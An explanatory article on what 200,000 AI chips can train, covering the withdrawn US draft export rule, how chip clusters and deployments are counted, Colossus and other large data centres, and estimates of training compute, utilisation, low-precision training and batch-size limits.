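# Clusters of 200,000 AI chips: what they can train and why governments draw lines there

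## What a cluster of 200,000 chips is and how it is counted

On 13 March 2026 the United States Commerce Department withdrew a draft export rule, as Bloomberg Government reported in *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). Under the draft, a company that wanted more than 200,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips in one foreign country would have needed that country's government to negotiate with Washington. The figure raises a technical question, whether that many chips are enough to train today's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, and a political one, why computing power on this scale concerns governments. The answers depend on what the 200,000 refers to, and people in the industry use such figures for several different things.

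### Chips, training and inference

An AI chip is a processor that does a very large number of simple calculations at once. Engineers also call it a GPU (graphics processing unit, after the chip's origin in video games) or an accelerator. Nvidia, an American company, designs the best-known ones, including the H100 (2022), the H200 (2024) and the faster GB300 (2025). The unit of work is the FLOP, one addition or multiplication of numbers with a fractional part, and a chip's speed is the number of FLOPs it completes each second, written FLOP/s. An H100 can reach almost a thousand trillion FLOP/s.

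AI companies use chips of this kind for three sorts of work, one of which is training. A language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, and training sets their values. The developer's software feeds the model a stretch of text, has it assign probabilities to the possible next words, and measures how far those probabilities were from the word that actually came next. It then calculates how a small change in each weight would have reduced the error, shifts all the weights slightly in that direction, and moves on to the next stretch of text. Nearly all of the arithmetic is multiplication of large tables of numbers, which engineers can divide among thousands of chips.

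Reinforcement learning usually comes after this and is also a form of training. The model attempts tasks, such as mathematics or programming problems, a grader scores the attempts, and the software adjusts the weights to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. Inference means running the finished model to answer requests. Reinforcement learning also involves running the model to produce many attempts, so much of its computation is effectively inference. A company can move the same chips between these kinds of work, so a chip count alone doesn't show how the chips are being used.

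### Cluster, site, deployment and user

A cluster is a group of chips with fast enough connections between them to work on one job. Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates the size of data centres from satellite images, permits and company filings, defines a site as a building or group of buildings, usually less than 10 km apart, with the same hardware owner or the same operator. The buildings don't have to be networked together. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) uses a somewhat narrower definition, a system on one contiguous campus that can support the training of large models.

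A company may split the chips at one site among many jobs or customers. It may also, in principle, join several campuses into one cluster, though Epoch AI describes this as uncommon so far and demonstrated only below the largest scale.

The draft rule instead counted all the chips one company owns in one country, whether or not a network joins them, which we call a "deployment" here. Ten buildings of 25,000 chips each, spread across a country and running separate jobs for separate customers, would make a deployment of 250,000 without containing a single cluster above 25,000. Conversely, two owners with 150,000 chips each could rent everything to the same developer, and neither would reach the 200,000 line. Press reports blurred the difference between clusters and deployments. For example, Tom's Hardware's *US govt preps sweeping export controls for Nvidia, AMD AI hardware* used the word "clusters"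 for 200,000 GPUs that a single company operates within one country. But the drafters knew the difference, since buyers seeking an exemption from the licence requirement would have had to run software that stops their chips from forming a cluster, according to Alper and Nellis of Reuters.

Another measure is a user's total capacity, meaning all the chips one developer uses, regardless of who owns them or where they are. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates this for five leading developers, counting everything they use for research, training and inference. This total can be far larger than any cluster the developer has used for one training run.

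### Colossus as a test case

Colossus, a data centre in a former appliance factory in Memphis, Tennessee, is a good test of these distinctions because it held almost exactly 200,000 chips in March 2025. Built by Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI), it was then the most powerful AI supercomputer that Pilz and colleagues knew of, with a peak speed they put at 2.0 × 10^20 FLOP/s. Its hardware cost an estimated $7 billion, and it needed about 300 megawatts (MW) of power, as much as 250,000 households.

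When xAI's chip count reached 200,000 in February 2025, it was reasonably accurate to say that the company "had a cluster of 200,000 chips". xAI both owned and used the chips, which were all on one site and of two closely related types, about 150,000 H100s and 50,000 H200s. Even so, the largest job used fewer chips than the site held. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) reports that the company spoke at the time of running jobs on more than 150,000 chips.

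In July 2025 xAI added 30,000 chips of the newer Blackwell generation, which includes the GB300. Epoch AI estimates that working capacity fell by about a quarter in September and October, while builders replaced the cooling equipment, and had recovered by November. On 6 May 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and competes with xAI, announced that it would rent the whole site. Quartz (2026) reported the companies' own figures of more than 300 MW and more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs. The GPU figure is slightly below the 230,000 total from earlier announcements.

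Anthropic was to get access within the month, and Epoch AI assumes it was using the site by 1 June. The deal added a user to Colossus without changing the site or the owner's deployment. If Colossus had been abroad and subject to the draft rule, its chips would still have counted as SpaceXAI's while Anthropic trained or ran models on them. The same pattern holds at Anthropic's other large sites. Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user of several Amazon data centres, but none of the computing power there would count as Anthropic's if it were counted by owner.

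SpaceXAI owns the successor site, Colossus 2, also in Memphis, and shares it with Anthropic and Cursor, a maker of programming software. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) matches satellite images to the filing that SpaceX made before selling shares to the public. The filing describes a first block of about 110,000 GB200s (the GB300's predecessor), a second of 110,000 GB300s and an expansion by at least 220,000 more GB300s. That makes 440,000 chips by June 2026, but the filing's totals don't show how many of them have ever worked together on one job.

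### The speed of one chip

Chips differ in speed, so counting them is not enough to measure a cluster. A single chip also works faster on numbers stored in fewer bits (binary digits), which are less precise. A 16-bit number takes up twice the space of an 8-bit number and can represent finer distinctions. Developers long trained their models in 32 bits, then moved to 16 and have partly moved to 8. So far, they have used 4-bit numbers mostly for inference, where lower precision does less harm.

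Manufacturers often advertise a speed twice the ordinary one, which complicates the comparison. The higher speed applies to "sparse" data, tables in which half the numbers are zero, in a fixed pattern, so the chip can skip them. Most training does not use such tables, so the figures below are the ordinary, "dense" speeds from Nvidia's specifications, in trillions of operations per second.

| Chip | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits | TPP | H100-equivalents |
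|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989 | 1,979 | no 4-bit mode | about 15,800 | 1 |
| H200 | 989 | 1,979 | no 4-bit mode | about 15,800 | 1 |
| GB300, one GPU | about 2,500 | about 5,000 | about 15,000 | about 60,000 | about 2.5 |

All of these are peak speeds, which no real training run sustains. The H200 has the same arithmetic units as the H100, but its larger and faster memory gives it a practical advantage that the table doesn't show.

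The name GB300 is also ambiguous. Strictly, it refers to a module, which Nvidia calls a "superchip", that joins one general-purpose processor to two B300 GPUs. An order for 200,000 GB300s could therefore mean 200,000 GPUs or 400,000. In practice, most people who write "GB300" in a chip count mean a single GPU. The SpaceX filing, for example, gives 220 MW for its 110,000 GB300 "processors", or 2 kilowatts each. Nvidia rates one B300 at up to 1.4 kilowatts, so 2 kilowatts is about right for one GPU and its share of the server, and too little for two. One GPU per chip is also the natural reading of the draft rule, and the calculations that follow use it, but a legal text would have to specify this.

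### Two common units: H100-equivalents and TPP

To compare stocks of different chips, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same peak speed. Epoch AI divides a chip's dense 8-bit speed by the H100's, which is 1,979 trillion operations per second. A GB300 counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents, which is consistent with estimates that the block of 110,000 GB300s at Colossus 2 added 278,000.

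Converting a chip count to H100-equivalents can greatly change how large a cluster appears. In early November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026) recorded a revision to the entry for a Huawei data centre at Wuhu in China. The entry now lists some 84,000 H20s, a slower Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market, and about 89,000 of Huawei's own Ascend chips in three versions. The total of roughly 173,000 chips is close to the number in the draft rule, but it equals only 53,000 H100-equivalents. The same number of GB300s would equal about 437,000, eight times as many.

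American export law has a unit of its own, total processing performance or TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, defines it as a chip's peak dense speed in trillions of operations per second, times the length in bits of the numbers. The multiplication makes up for the fact that chips usually double their speed when the numbers are half as long. For an H100 the result is the same either way:

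- at 16 bits, 989 × 16 = 15,824
- at 8 bits, 1,979 × 8 = 15,832

Both figures round to 15,800. A GB300 gives 2,500 × 16 = 40,000 at 16 bits and 5,000 × 8 = 40,000 at 8 bits. At 4 bits it gives 15,000 × 4 = 60,000, because Nvidia made the 4-bit mode three times as fast as the 8-bit mode rather than twice. When the results differ, the highest one counts, so the TPP of a GB300 is about 60,000.

A GB300 therefore counts as 2.5 H100s by Epoch AI's method and 3.8 by TPP, which makes 200,000 of them equivalent to about 505,000 or 760,000 H100s. The lower figure is the better guide for training in 16 or 8 bits, because TPP includes a 4-bit speed that mainly benefits inference. Neither unit accounts for memory or the connections between chips, both of which affect how much of the peak speed a company can use.

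Even when all the chips come from Nvidia's leading line, "200,000 chips" can mean 200,000 H100-equivalents, as at Colossus in early 2025, about 505,000 if the chips are single GB300s, or about a million if each one counted is a superchip.

### Racks, megawatts and dollars

Nvidia's standard rack for the GB300 holds 72 GPUs on one fast internal network, so 200,000 GPUs fill about 2,800 racks. Their combined peak speed is about 5 × 10^20 FLOP/s at 16 bits, two and a half times that of Colossus in March 2025, and about 10^21 FLOP/s at 8 bits.

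Two recent expansions give a basis for estimating the power and the cost. The block of 110,000 GB300s at Colossus 2 added 251 MW and $9.5 billion to Epoch AI's estimates for the site. At Abilene in Texas, where Oracle owns a data centre that OpenAI uses, a step of 100,800 B300s (exactly 1,400 racks) added 206 MW and $7.8 billion in Epoch AI's change log. Scaled up in proportion to 200,000 chips:

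| Basis | H100-equivalents | IT power | Capital cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 505,000 | about 456 MW | about $17 billion |
| Abilene | 506,000 | about 409 MW | about $15.5 billion |

"IT power" is the capacity available to the computing hardware alone. To include cooling and other overheads, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) multiplies IT power by 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and by 1.4 for others. That puts the whole facility between 490 and 640 MW. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average.

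These figures are estimates based on other estimates. Epoch AI expects its IT power figures to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, though figures based on a disclosed chip count, as at Colossus 2, are more reliable. Cost estimates also vary with what they include. For the same 200,000 chips at Colossus in early 2025, Pilz and colleagues estimated $7 billion and Epoch AI estimated $10.5 billion. The lower figure is for buying the hardware and the higher one is for the capital cost of the data centre, which presumably explains most of the gap.

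By Epoch AI's figures, 200,000 GB300s have two and a half times the computing power of the original Colossus, but cost only about one and a half times as much and use about one and a half times the electricity. Most of the improvement comes from the chips, so a threshold set as a number of chips permits more computing power with each generation.

### How rare the scale is

In January 2019, Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, had 27,648 chips, the most of any leading AI supercomputer. Pilz and colleagues collected data on about 500 systems that started up between then and early 2025, and fitted trends to those that had ranked among the ten most powerful in the world. Peak speed grew 2.5-fold a year, doubling every nine months, because the number of chips and the speed of each chip both grew 1.6-fold a year. Power requirements doubled every year, and hardware costs nearly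 doubled. They calculated that if the trends continued, the leading system of June 2030 would have two million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts, about the output of nine nuclear reactors. Their data covered only an estimated 10 to 20% of the world's capacity, but the trends depend on the largest systems, which are hard to hide.

Growth has been faster since then. Epoch AI estimates that the record for a single site has grown 3.3-fold a year since August 2024, doubling every seven months. The estimate is based on only ten record-holders. When Epoch AI randomly varied the data to reflect uncertainty in the figures, most results fell between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold a year.

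By mid-June 2026, the scale of the original Colossus was no longer unusual. The table behind that analysis lists 13 sites with more than 200,000 H100-equivalents in operation and a 14th, a Meta data centre at Jeffersonville, with about 200,000. Four of the 13 exceed 200,000 by 10% or less, well within the margin of error, so the true number of sites above it could be a little lower. At least one more site has since passed 200,000. Lake Mariner, which Anthropic uses, reached 293,000 at the end of October.

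Far fewer sites match 200,000 GB300s, or about 505,000 H100-equivalents. All these estimates come from Epoch AI's *AI data centers* (2026), a database last updated on 23 November 2026. Colossus 2 is first in its newest ranking, and the top five are as follows.

| Site | Owner | H100-equivalents | IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,475,000 | 1,246 MW |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 1,019,000 | 824 MW |
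| New Carlisle | Amazon | 818,000 | 1,037 MW |
| Prometheus | Meta | 770,000 | 676 MW |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 769,000 | 636 MW |

A slightly older edition adds a Google site at Pryor, Oklahoma, with 637,000 according to Epoch AI. At least six sites, each with a different owner, therefore exceed the draft rule's level in computing power. A count of GB300s would miss some of them, because Amazon fills its data centres mainly with Trainium, a chip of its own design, and Google with its TPUs. Colossus 2 and Abilene each hold more than 300,000 GB300s or B300s, so they exceed the figure even on the most literal reading.

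The quantity is still large relative to the world's stock of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20.2 million H100s by the end of 2025, and 200,000 GB300s amount to 2.5% of that total.

All six of these sites are in the United States, so an export rule would not have applied to them. The largest foreign site by power in the Epoch AI ranking with the Google figure was DayOne Nusajaya in Johor Bahru, Malaysia, at 473 MW. In the June table, it was on track to reach about 490,000 H100-equivalents by October, just under the equivalent of 200,000 GB300s. The table doesn't list an owner for the site's chips, and under the draft, ownership would have determined whether they were counted together with other chips in Malaysia.

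## How much training 200,000 chips can do

Four numbers determine how much training a cluster can do:

training compute (FLOP) = number of chips × peak speed of one chip (FLOP/s) × utilisation × time (seconds)

Utilisation is the share of the peak speed that goes into useful work. Ninety days are 7,776,000 seconds, so at a utilisation of 40%, 200,000 H100s produce

200,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 6 × 10^26 FLOP.

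The same number of GB300s, working with 16-bit numbers, produce about 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP, two and a half times as much.

The GB300 result assumes a peak of 2,500 trillion FLOP/s per chip. Nvidia advertises 360,000 trillion for a rack of 72 chips, or 5,000 trillion per chip, which falls to 2,500 trillion once the doubling for sparse data is removed. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), a report on training software, uses 2,250 trillion for the B300, which would lower the result by 10%.

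Developers also use this formula to work out which legal duties apply to them. *EngGPT2* (2026), a report on a small language model, multiplies the chips' peak speed by their measured utilisation and the running time to get 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP. That is less than a hundredth of the 10^25 FLOP at which the European Union's AI Act adds obligations for systemic risk.

### How much of the peak speed a run uses

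Chips in a cluster spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Engineers measure how much useful work they do with "model FLOPs utilisation", or MFU. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) defines it as the number of tokens (words or parts of words) the cluster processes per second, multiplied by the operations the model needs for each token and divided by the cluster's peak speed. MFU counts only the operations that the model itself requires. Training software often discards intermediate results to save memory and recalculates them later, which keeps the chips busy without raising the MFU.

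*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) advises developers to aim for utilisation above 40%. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) reports about 54% at 16-bit precision in benchmarks of Llama 3 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion weights, on 576 to 2,304 H100s. When Meta trained the model itself on 16,000 H100s, it reached 41%, and 38% in a later stage with longer texts. In Patel and Nishball's tests of GPT-3, an older model, on 128 H100s, software improvements alone raised utilisation from 34% to 54% during 2024.

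Mixture-of-experts models tend to have lower utilisation. Most of their layers consist of many separate blocks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. The chips have to send tokens back and forth between experts, and each expert has less arithmetic to do. Reflection, a company that publishes its models' weights, trained a mixture-of-experts model called Beam on 6,144 GB300s. The Reflection Team's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a utilisation of 21% while the run was going steadily.

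Nvidia's own benchmarks look better. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports 1,233 trillion FLOP/s per GB300 for DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese mixture-of-experts model, or 49% of the 16-bit peak. But the engineers forced tokens to spread evenly across the experts, which doesn't happen by itself in a real model.

Smaller runs don't always use their chips better. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports 56% utilisation on H100s, while *Mecellem Models* (2026) reports about 20% for small models on up to 400 H100s. Utilisation of 40% is therefore a reasonable assumption for a skilled developer, but 20% is quite possible. None of these runs used more than about 16,000 chips, so applying their figures to 200,000 is an extrapolation.

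### What 8-bit and 4-bit numbers add

In theory, the doubled peak speed at 8 bits would let 200,000 H100s do 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days, and 200,000 GB300s 3.1 × 10^27. The real gain is smaller, because faster arithmetic leaves the chips waiting for a larger share of the time. In the Llama 3 405B benchmarks, utilisation was 54% of the 16-bit peak but only about 43% of the 8-bit peak, so useful output per chip rose by a factor of 1.6, from about 530 to 850 trillion FLOP/s.

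Reported utilisation percentages can mislead because some engineers compare the speed of 8-bit runs with the chip's 16-bit peak. *Supercharging Olmo-core* does this and warns that the result is not a share of the 8-bit peak. Hu (2026), in *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining*, can report 86% utilisation for a 4-bit run because of the same convention.

Four-bit numbers offer the largest gain in theory. Nvidia's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) lists 4-bit multiplication on the GB300 at six times the 16-bit speed. At 40% of that peak speed, 200,000 chips would perform 9.3 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days. Training can't get near this figure because only part of the work can be done at such low precision. Nvidia's method keeps about 15% of the main layers at higher precision, along with attention, the part of the model that relates the tokens of a text to one another. It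 also stores the master copy of the weights in 32 bits.

The remaining high-precision work limits the gain. If the part suited to 4 bits takes three quarters of the running time, making it six times as fast cuts the total to 0.25 + 0.75/6 = 0.375 of what it was, so the whole run becomes only 2.7 times as fast. Converting the numbers to 4 bits also takes time. Hu measured the result for a model with 8 billion weights on Blackwell chips. Each chip processed 18,800 tokens per second at 16 bits, 27,600 at 4 bits with Nvidia's standard software (1.5 times as many), and 37,900 with the fastest of Hu's own programs (twice as many).

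The table applies these gains to 200,000 GB300s running for 90 days, with 40% utilisation at 16 bits as the baseline. Its figures are rough because the 8-bit gain was measured on H100s and the 4-bit gain on a small model.

| Number format | FLOP at 40% of peak | FLOP with the measured gain |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 1.6 × 10^27 | 1.6 × 10^27 |
| 8 bits | 3.1 × 10^27 | about 2.5 × 10^27 |
| 4 bits | 9.3 × 10^27 | 2.3 to 3.1 × 10^27 |

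Nvidia found that training in 4 bits instead of 8 made a model only slightly worse. It trained a model with 12 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens both ways. The 4-bit version's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, ended slightly more than 1.5% higher. It scored almost the same as the 8-bit version on most tests (62.58% against 62.62% on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam) but was somewhat weaker at programming.

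Keeping some layers in high precision seems to be essential. In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) put every layer of an 8-billion-weight model into 4 bits, and training broke down after 300 billion tokens. With the last 15% of the network in 16 bits, the same model reached a trillion tokens with a loss less than 1.2% above that of a 16-bit version. They also found that methods that look good early can fall behind later, and that the ranking settled only well after 150 billion tokens, so short trials are a poor guide to a long run.

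The largest published example of 4-bit training also comes from Nvidia, which sells the chips. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model trained in 4 bits on 20 trillion tokens. At three points in the run, the engineers copied the model and continued training the copy in 16 bits. The loss differed by less than 0.4% on average. With a smaller model in the same family, described in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), they tried switching to 8 bits late in the run. The loss improved, but the scores on tasks did not. Four-bit training therefore works at a substantial scale, but its measured speed advantage over 8-bit training is so far modest, and most of the sixfold peak on the specification sheet has not been achieved in practice.

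### How many chips a given model needs

The number of chips needed for a training run is its total compute divided by what one chip can do in the time available. In 90 days at 40% of peak speed and 16-bit precision, an H100 does about 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP and a GB300 about 7.8 × 10^21. Nvidia said in September 2025 that a frontier model requires "tens to hundreds of yottaflops" (a yottaflop is 10^24 FLOP). The first two rows of the table are within that range, and the other two are above it.

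| Training compute (FLOP) | H100s needed for 90 days | GB300s needed for 90 days | Time on 200,000 H100s | Time on 200,000 GB300s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^25 | 6,500 | 2,600 | 3 days | 1 day |
| 5 × 10^26 | 163,000 | 64,000 | 73 days | 29 days |
| 10^27 | 325,000 | 129,000 | 146 days | 58 days |
| 5 × 10^27 | 1.6 million | 643,000 | 731 days | 289 days |

A training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would have occupied most of the original Colossus for three months. With GB300s, it takes less than a third of the number of chips in the draft export rule. A company could therefore do a run of this size with far fewer than 200,000 chips, if all of them worked on it. The times for the smallest model are theoretical, because engineers may not be able to split such a short job across 200,000 chips.

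### From compute to the size of a model

A rule of thumb connects training compute with the model:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of weights, also called parameters, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* explains the 6 as the approximate number of operations per weight for each token. The model performs one multiplication and one addition per weight to process the token, then about four more operations per weight to work out how the weights should change.

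Llama 3 405B has 405 billion weights, and Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens. The rule gives 6 × 405 × 10^9 × 15 × 10^12, or about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. At the 41% utilisation Meta reported, its 16,000 H100s would take about 65 days of uninterrupted work. In principle, 200,000 H100s at 40% utilisation would take a little over five days.

For a mixture-of-experts model, N has to be the number of active weights, those used to process each token. Beam has 501.3 billion weights, of which 23.4 billion are active, and Reflection trained it on 23.8 trillion tokens, so the rule gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using the total number of weights would give a result 21 times too high. By the same rule, Nemotron 3 Ultra, with 55 billion active weights, took about 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP. That was the largest published 4-bit run, and a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would take about 75 times as much compute.

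The rule also leaves out the part of the attention calculation that grows with the length of the text. The guide's formula adds 12 × layers × width × text length to the operations per token. For a model of Beam's dimensions reading 16,384 tokens at once, this would add 37%. Beam limits attention in five out of every six layers to the nearest 512 tokens, which reduces the increase to about 7%.

The 40% assumption can also be checked against Beam, because its report gives both the number of chips and the duration. Beam's training took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP on 6,144 GB300s over 21.9 days, which is only 11 to 13% of the chips' peak, depending on whether that peak is 2,500 or 2,250 trillion FLOP/s. The report gives 21% for steady running, and the overall figure is presumably lower because of interruptions and slower phases. At the same output per chip, 200,000 GB300s would do about 4.5 × 10^26 FLOP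 in 90 days, less than 200,000 H100s would do at 40%, even though the GB300 has a higher peak. Beam was Reflection's first open-weight model, and more experienced developers may well do better.

Reinforcement learning is a more serious problem for the 6 × N × D rule. If D is the size of the training data, the rule leaves out the compute used to generate the model's attempts. Generating text also leaves much of a chip's arithmetic capacity unused, because the model produces tokens one after another and the chip has to read the model's weights from memory each time.

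For Beam, this stage took about 294,000 chip-days, compared with 135,000 for pretraining, the initial training on text. Reflection used about 10,500 GB300s for roughly four weeks and generated more than 100 million attempts. Between 3.9 and 5.4 chips produced attempts for every chip that updated the weights, so about 80 to 84% of the chips were doing inference. If a developer divided 90 days on 200,000 GB300s in the same proportion, pretraining would get about 28 days and, at 40% utilisation, about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

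### Why runs don't last for years

In the formula, doubling the training time has the same effect as doubling the number of chips, so a developer with a small cluster could in theory compensate by training for longer. The table shows how training compute varies with duration and utilisation for 200,000 GB300s at 16-bit precision. The figures for the same number of H100s are 0.4 times as large.

| Utilisation | 30 days | 90 days | 180 days |
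|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.6 × 10^26 | 7.8 × 10^26 | 1.6 × 10^27 |
| 40% | 5.2 × 10^26 | 1.6 × 10^27 | 3.1 × 10^27 |
| 55% | 7.1 × 10^26 | 2.1 × 10^27 | 4.3 × 10^27 |

The highest value is more than 16 times the lowest, with exactly the same chips.

Very long runs, however, are usually a bad investment. In *The longest training run*, Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) argued that a run of more than 14 or 15 months would do worse than one that started later with better chips and algorithms. The simplest version of the argument, which *Empirical evidence against the longest training run* also sets out, considers only improvements in chips. A developer wants the best model by a fixed date, and the computing power that a dollar buys grows at a rate g per year. Starting later gives the developer faster chips but less time to use them. The total computation in a run of L years is proportional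 to L × e^(−gL), which is largest when L = 1/g. With the growth rate estimated at the time, 0.281, the best length was 42.6 months.

Better algorithms considerably shorten the longest training run worth doing, since a run that starts later gets more out of every FLOP. Epoch AI has updated the estimate, with algorithms improving 3-fold a year and chips 1.35-fold a year for the same price. The growth rates are the natural logarithms of these numbers, 1.10 and 0.30, which add up to 1.40. The longest run worth doing is one divided by 1.40, which is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months.

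The length of the longest sensible run depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress, which could be anywhere from 2-fold to 6-fold a year, and Epoch AI's range is 6.1 to 14.2 months. In the scenarios of *The longest training run*, including budget growth as well reduced the limit to 2.5 months, because a developer who waited could afford more chips. Epoch AI now gives budget growth less weight, since a developer can add new chips to a run that has already started.

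Most developers have stayed below these upper limits, but runs have been getting longer. Epoch AI found that the training time of leading language models had grown by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020, and projected that it would reach the limit around May 2027, with a range from August 2025 to September 2029. If that trend has held, the largest runs of late 2026 last about seven months. In that time, 200,000 GB300s at 40% utilisation would do about 3.7 × 10^27 FLOP, more than twice the 90-day figure.

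## How so many chips are made to work on one training run

To train one model on 200,000 chips, a developer has to divide every step of the training among the chips, move partial results between them in time for the next step, and keep the run going when some of them break. These tasks get harder as the number of chips grows, so a company can own 200,000 chips and still use far fewer in its largest run. The formula for training compute doesn't account for this difficulty, because it treats all the chips as one very fast machine.

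### How developers divide a training step

Each training step works on a batch of text and ends with a small change to every weight. Engineers call the list of calculated changes the gradient. *Agora* (2026), a proposal for training models over the internet, describes ordinary training as a series of barriers. All copies of the model start a step with identical weights, exchange their gradients and apply the same update. No chip can start the next step until the slowest chip has finished the current one.

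Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, distinguish four ways to divide the work:

- Data parallelism: the developer makes several copies of the model and gives each copy a different part of the batch.
- Tensor parallelism: several chips share the tables of weights within one layer, and each does part of the multiplication.
- Pipeline parallelism: each group of chips holds a few consecutive layers and passes its results to the next group.
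- Expert parallelism: the experts of a mixture-of-experts model sit on different chips.

Large runs combine these methods. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta combined them to train Llama 3 405B. Meta split each layer across a group of eight chips. Each group held about eight of the model's 126 layers, so one copy of the model took 16 groups, or 128 chips. Meta ran 128 copies on 16,384 chips. Each batch had 2,048 sequences of 8,192 tokens, or about 16 million tokens, and each copy processed 16 sequences per step.

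### What the chips exchange

Chips that share a layer must combine their partial results within every layer, so they need the fastest connection. Meta kept each group of eight in a single server, where Nvidia's NVLink connects the chips directly. Pipeline groups exchange data only where one group's layers end and the next group's begin. Copies of the model exchange gradients once per step, and much of this exchange can happen while the chips are still calculating, so slower connections delay training less.

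The chips still have to exchange a lot of data. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph show that to add up a number across N participants and give everyone the total, each participant has to receive at least 2(N − 1)/N numbers, which is close to two when N is large. Each copy of Llama 3 405B therefore receives about 800 billion numbers per step, or 6.3 billion for each of its 128 chips. At 32 bits per number, that is 25 gigabytes per chip, which takes half a second on the 400-gigabit links Meta used. A whole step took about six seconds at the speed Meta reported, so there was enough time for the exchange.

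With 200,000 H100s and the same batch, the calculation would take half a second, about as long as the exchange. A cluster this size needs a larger model, a larger batch or both, so that there is enough calculation between exchanges to keep the chips busy.

Messages between chips take longer to arrive when the chips are farther apart. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that Meta built to join more than 100,000 chips in several neighbouring buildings. The delay for a message to another rack in the same zone of a building is 7 times that within a rack, rising to 15 times for another zone and 30 times for another building. The chips could also send 2.8 times as much data as the connections between zones and between buildings can carry. In the Llama 3 network, the ratio between zones was seven. Meta therefore keeps each copy of the model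 within one zone or building, so that only the exchange between copies has to cross the slower links.

### The limit on batch size

The simplest way to use more chips is to add copies of the model, but each copy needs text to work on. When Meta went from 8,192 to 16,384 chips without enlarging the batch, each copy's share fell from 32 sequences to 16, and utilisation fell from 43% to 41%. With the same batch and the same number of chips per copy, 200,000 chips would hold about 1,560 copies with 1.3 sequences each. Pipelines work badly with so little text, because the later groups of chips are idle at the start of a step while they wait for the first results, and the earlier groups are idle at the end when they run out of work. If each sequence passes through separately, the ratio of idle time to useful work would be about 12 times as large as with 16 sequences.

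So the batch has to grow. In small batches, twice as many examples give a much better estimate of the right change in the weights, and the model reaches the same quality in half as many steps. In large batches, the additional examples mostly repeat information that the gradient already contains. The point where the benefit fades is the critical batch size. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, describe the trade-off with two equations:

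data needed = minimum data × (1 + B/B_crit)

steps needed = minimum steps × (1 + B_crit/B)

B is the batch size and B_crit the critical batch size. The equations give the following values.

| Batch size, as a multiple of the critical size | Data needed, as a multiple of the minimum | Steps needed, as a multiple of the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
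| 10 | 11 | 1.1 |

If a developer already at the critical batch size doubles both the number of chips and the batch size, training takes 50% more computation and finishes 25% sooner. With further increases, the trade-off between computation and time gets rapidly worse.

The critical batch size grows with the amount of training data, which helps the owners of large clusters. Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, trained models with 85 million to 1.2 billion weights and varied model size and the amount of data separately. More data raised the critical batch size considerably, while a larger model hardly changed it. Bergsma and colleagues found the same, as did *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026).

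Zhang and colleagues define a stricter limit as the batch size at which a run needs 20% more data than the minimum. Their formula for a model with 302 million weights is 22.91 × D^0.47 tokens, where D is the number of training tokens. For the 15 trillion tokens of Llama 3, the limit would be about 36 million tokens, roughly twice the batch Meta used. This extrapolates very far from small experiments, but it suggests that Meta could have used a somewhat larger batch. Four times as much data would roughly double the limit.

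The batch limit therefore mainly affects small runs. Nobody can train a small model in a day just by spreading the work over 200,000 chips, but a run large enough to occupy the cluster for months can use larger batches. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph combined batch size, data movement and delay in a theoretical model of H100 clusters. They estimated that utilisation in a three-month run would begin to fall significantly above about 10^28 FLOP, which would take over three million H100s at 40% utilisation. Their assumptions are somewhat optimistic, but 200,000 chips of either generation are far below this limit.

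### How often something breaks

Since all the chips wait for one another, a single faulty one can stop the whole run. In 54 days of training Llama 3 405B, Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions, about one every three hours, and 47 planned ones. Confirmed or suspected hardware problems caused about 78% of the unexpected ones. Meta still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training, because software handled nearly all the restarts. Engineers had to intervene significantly only three times.

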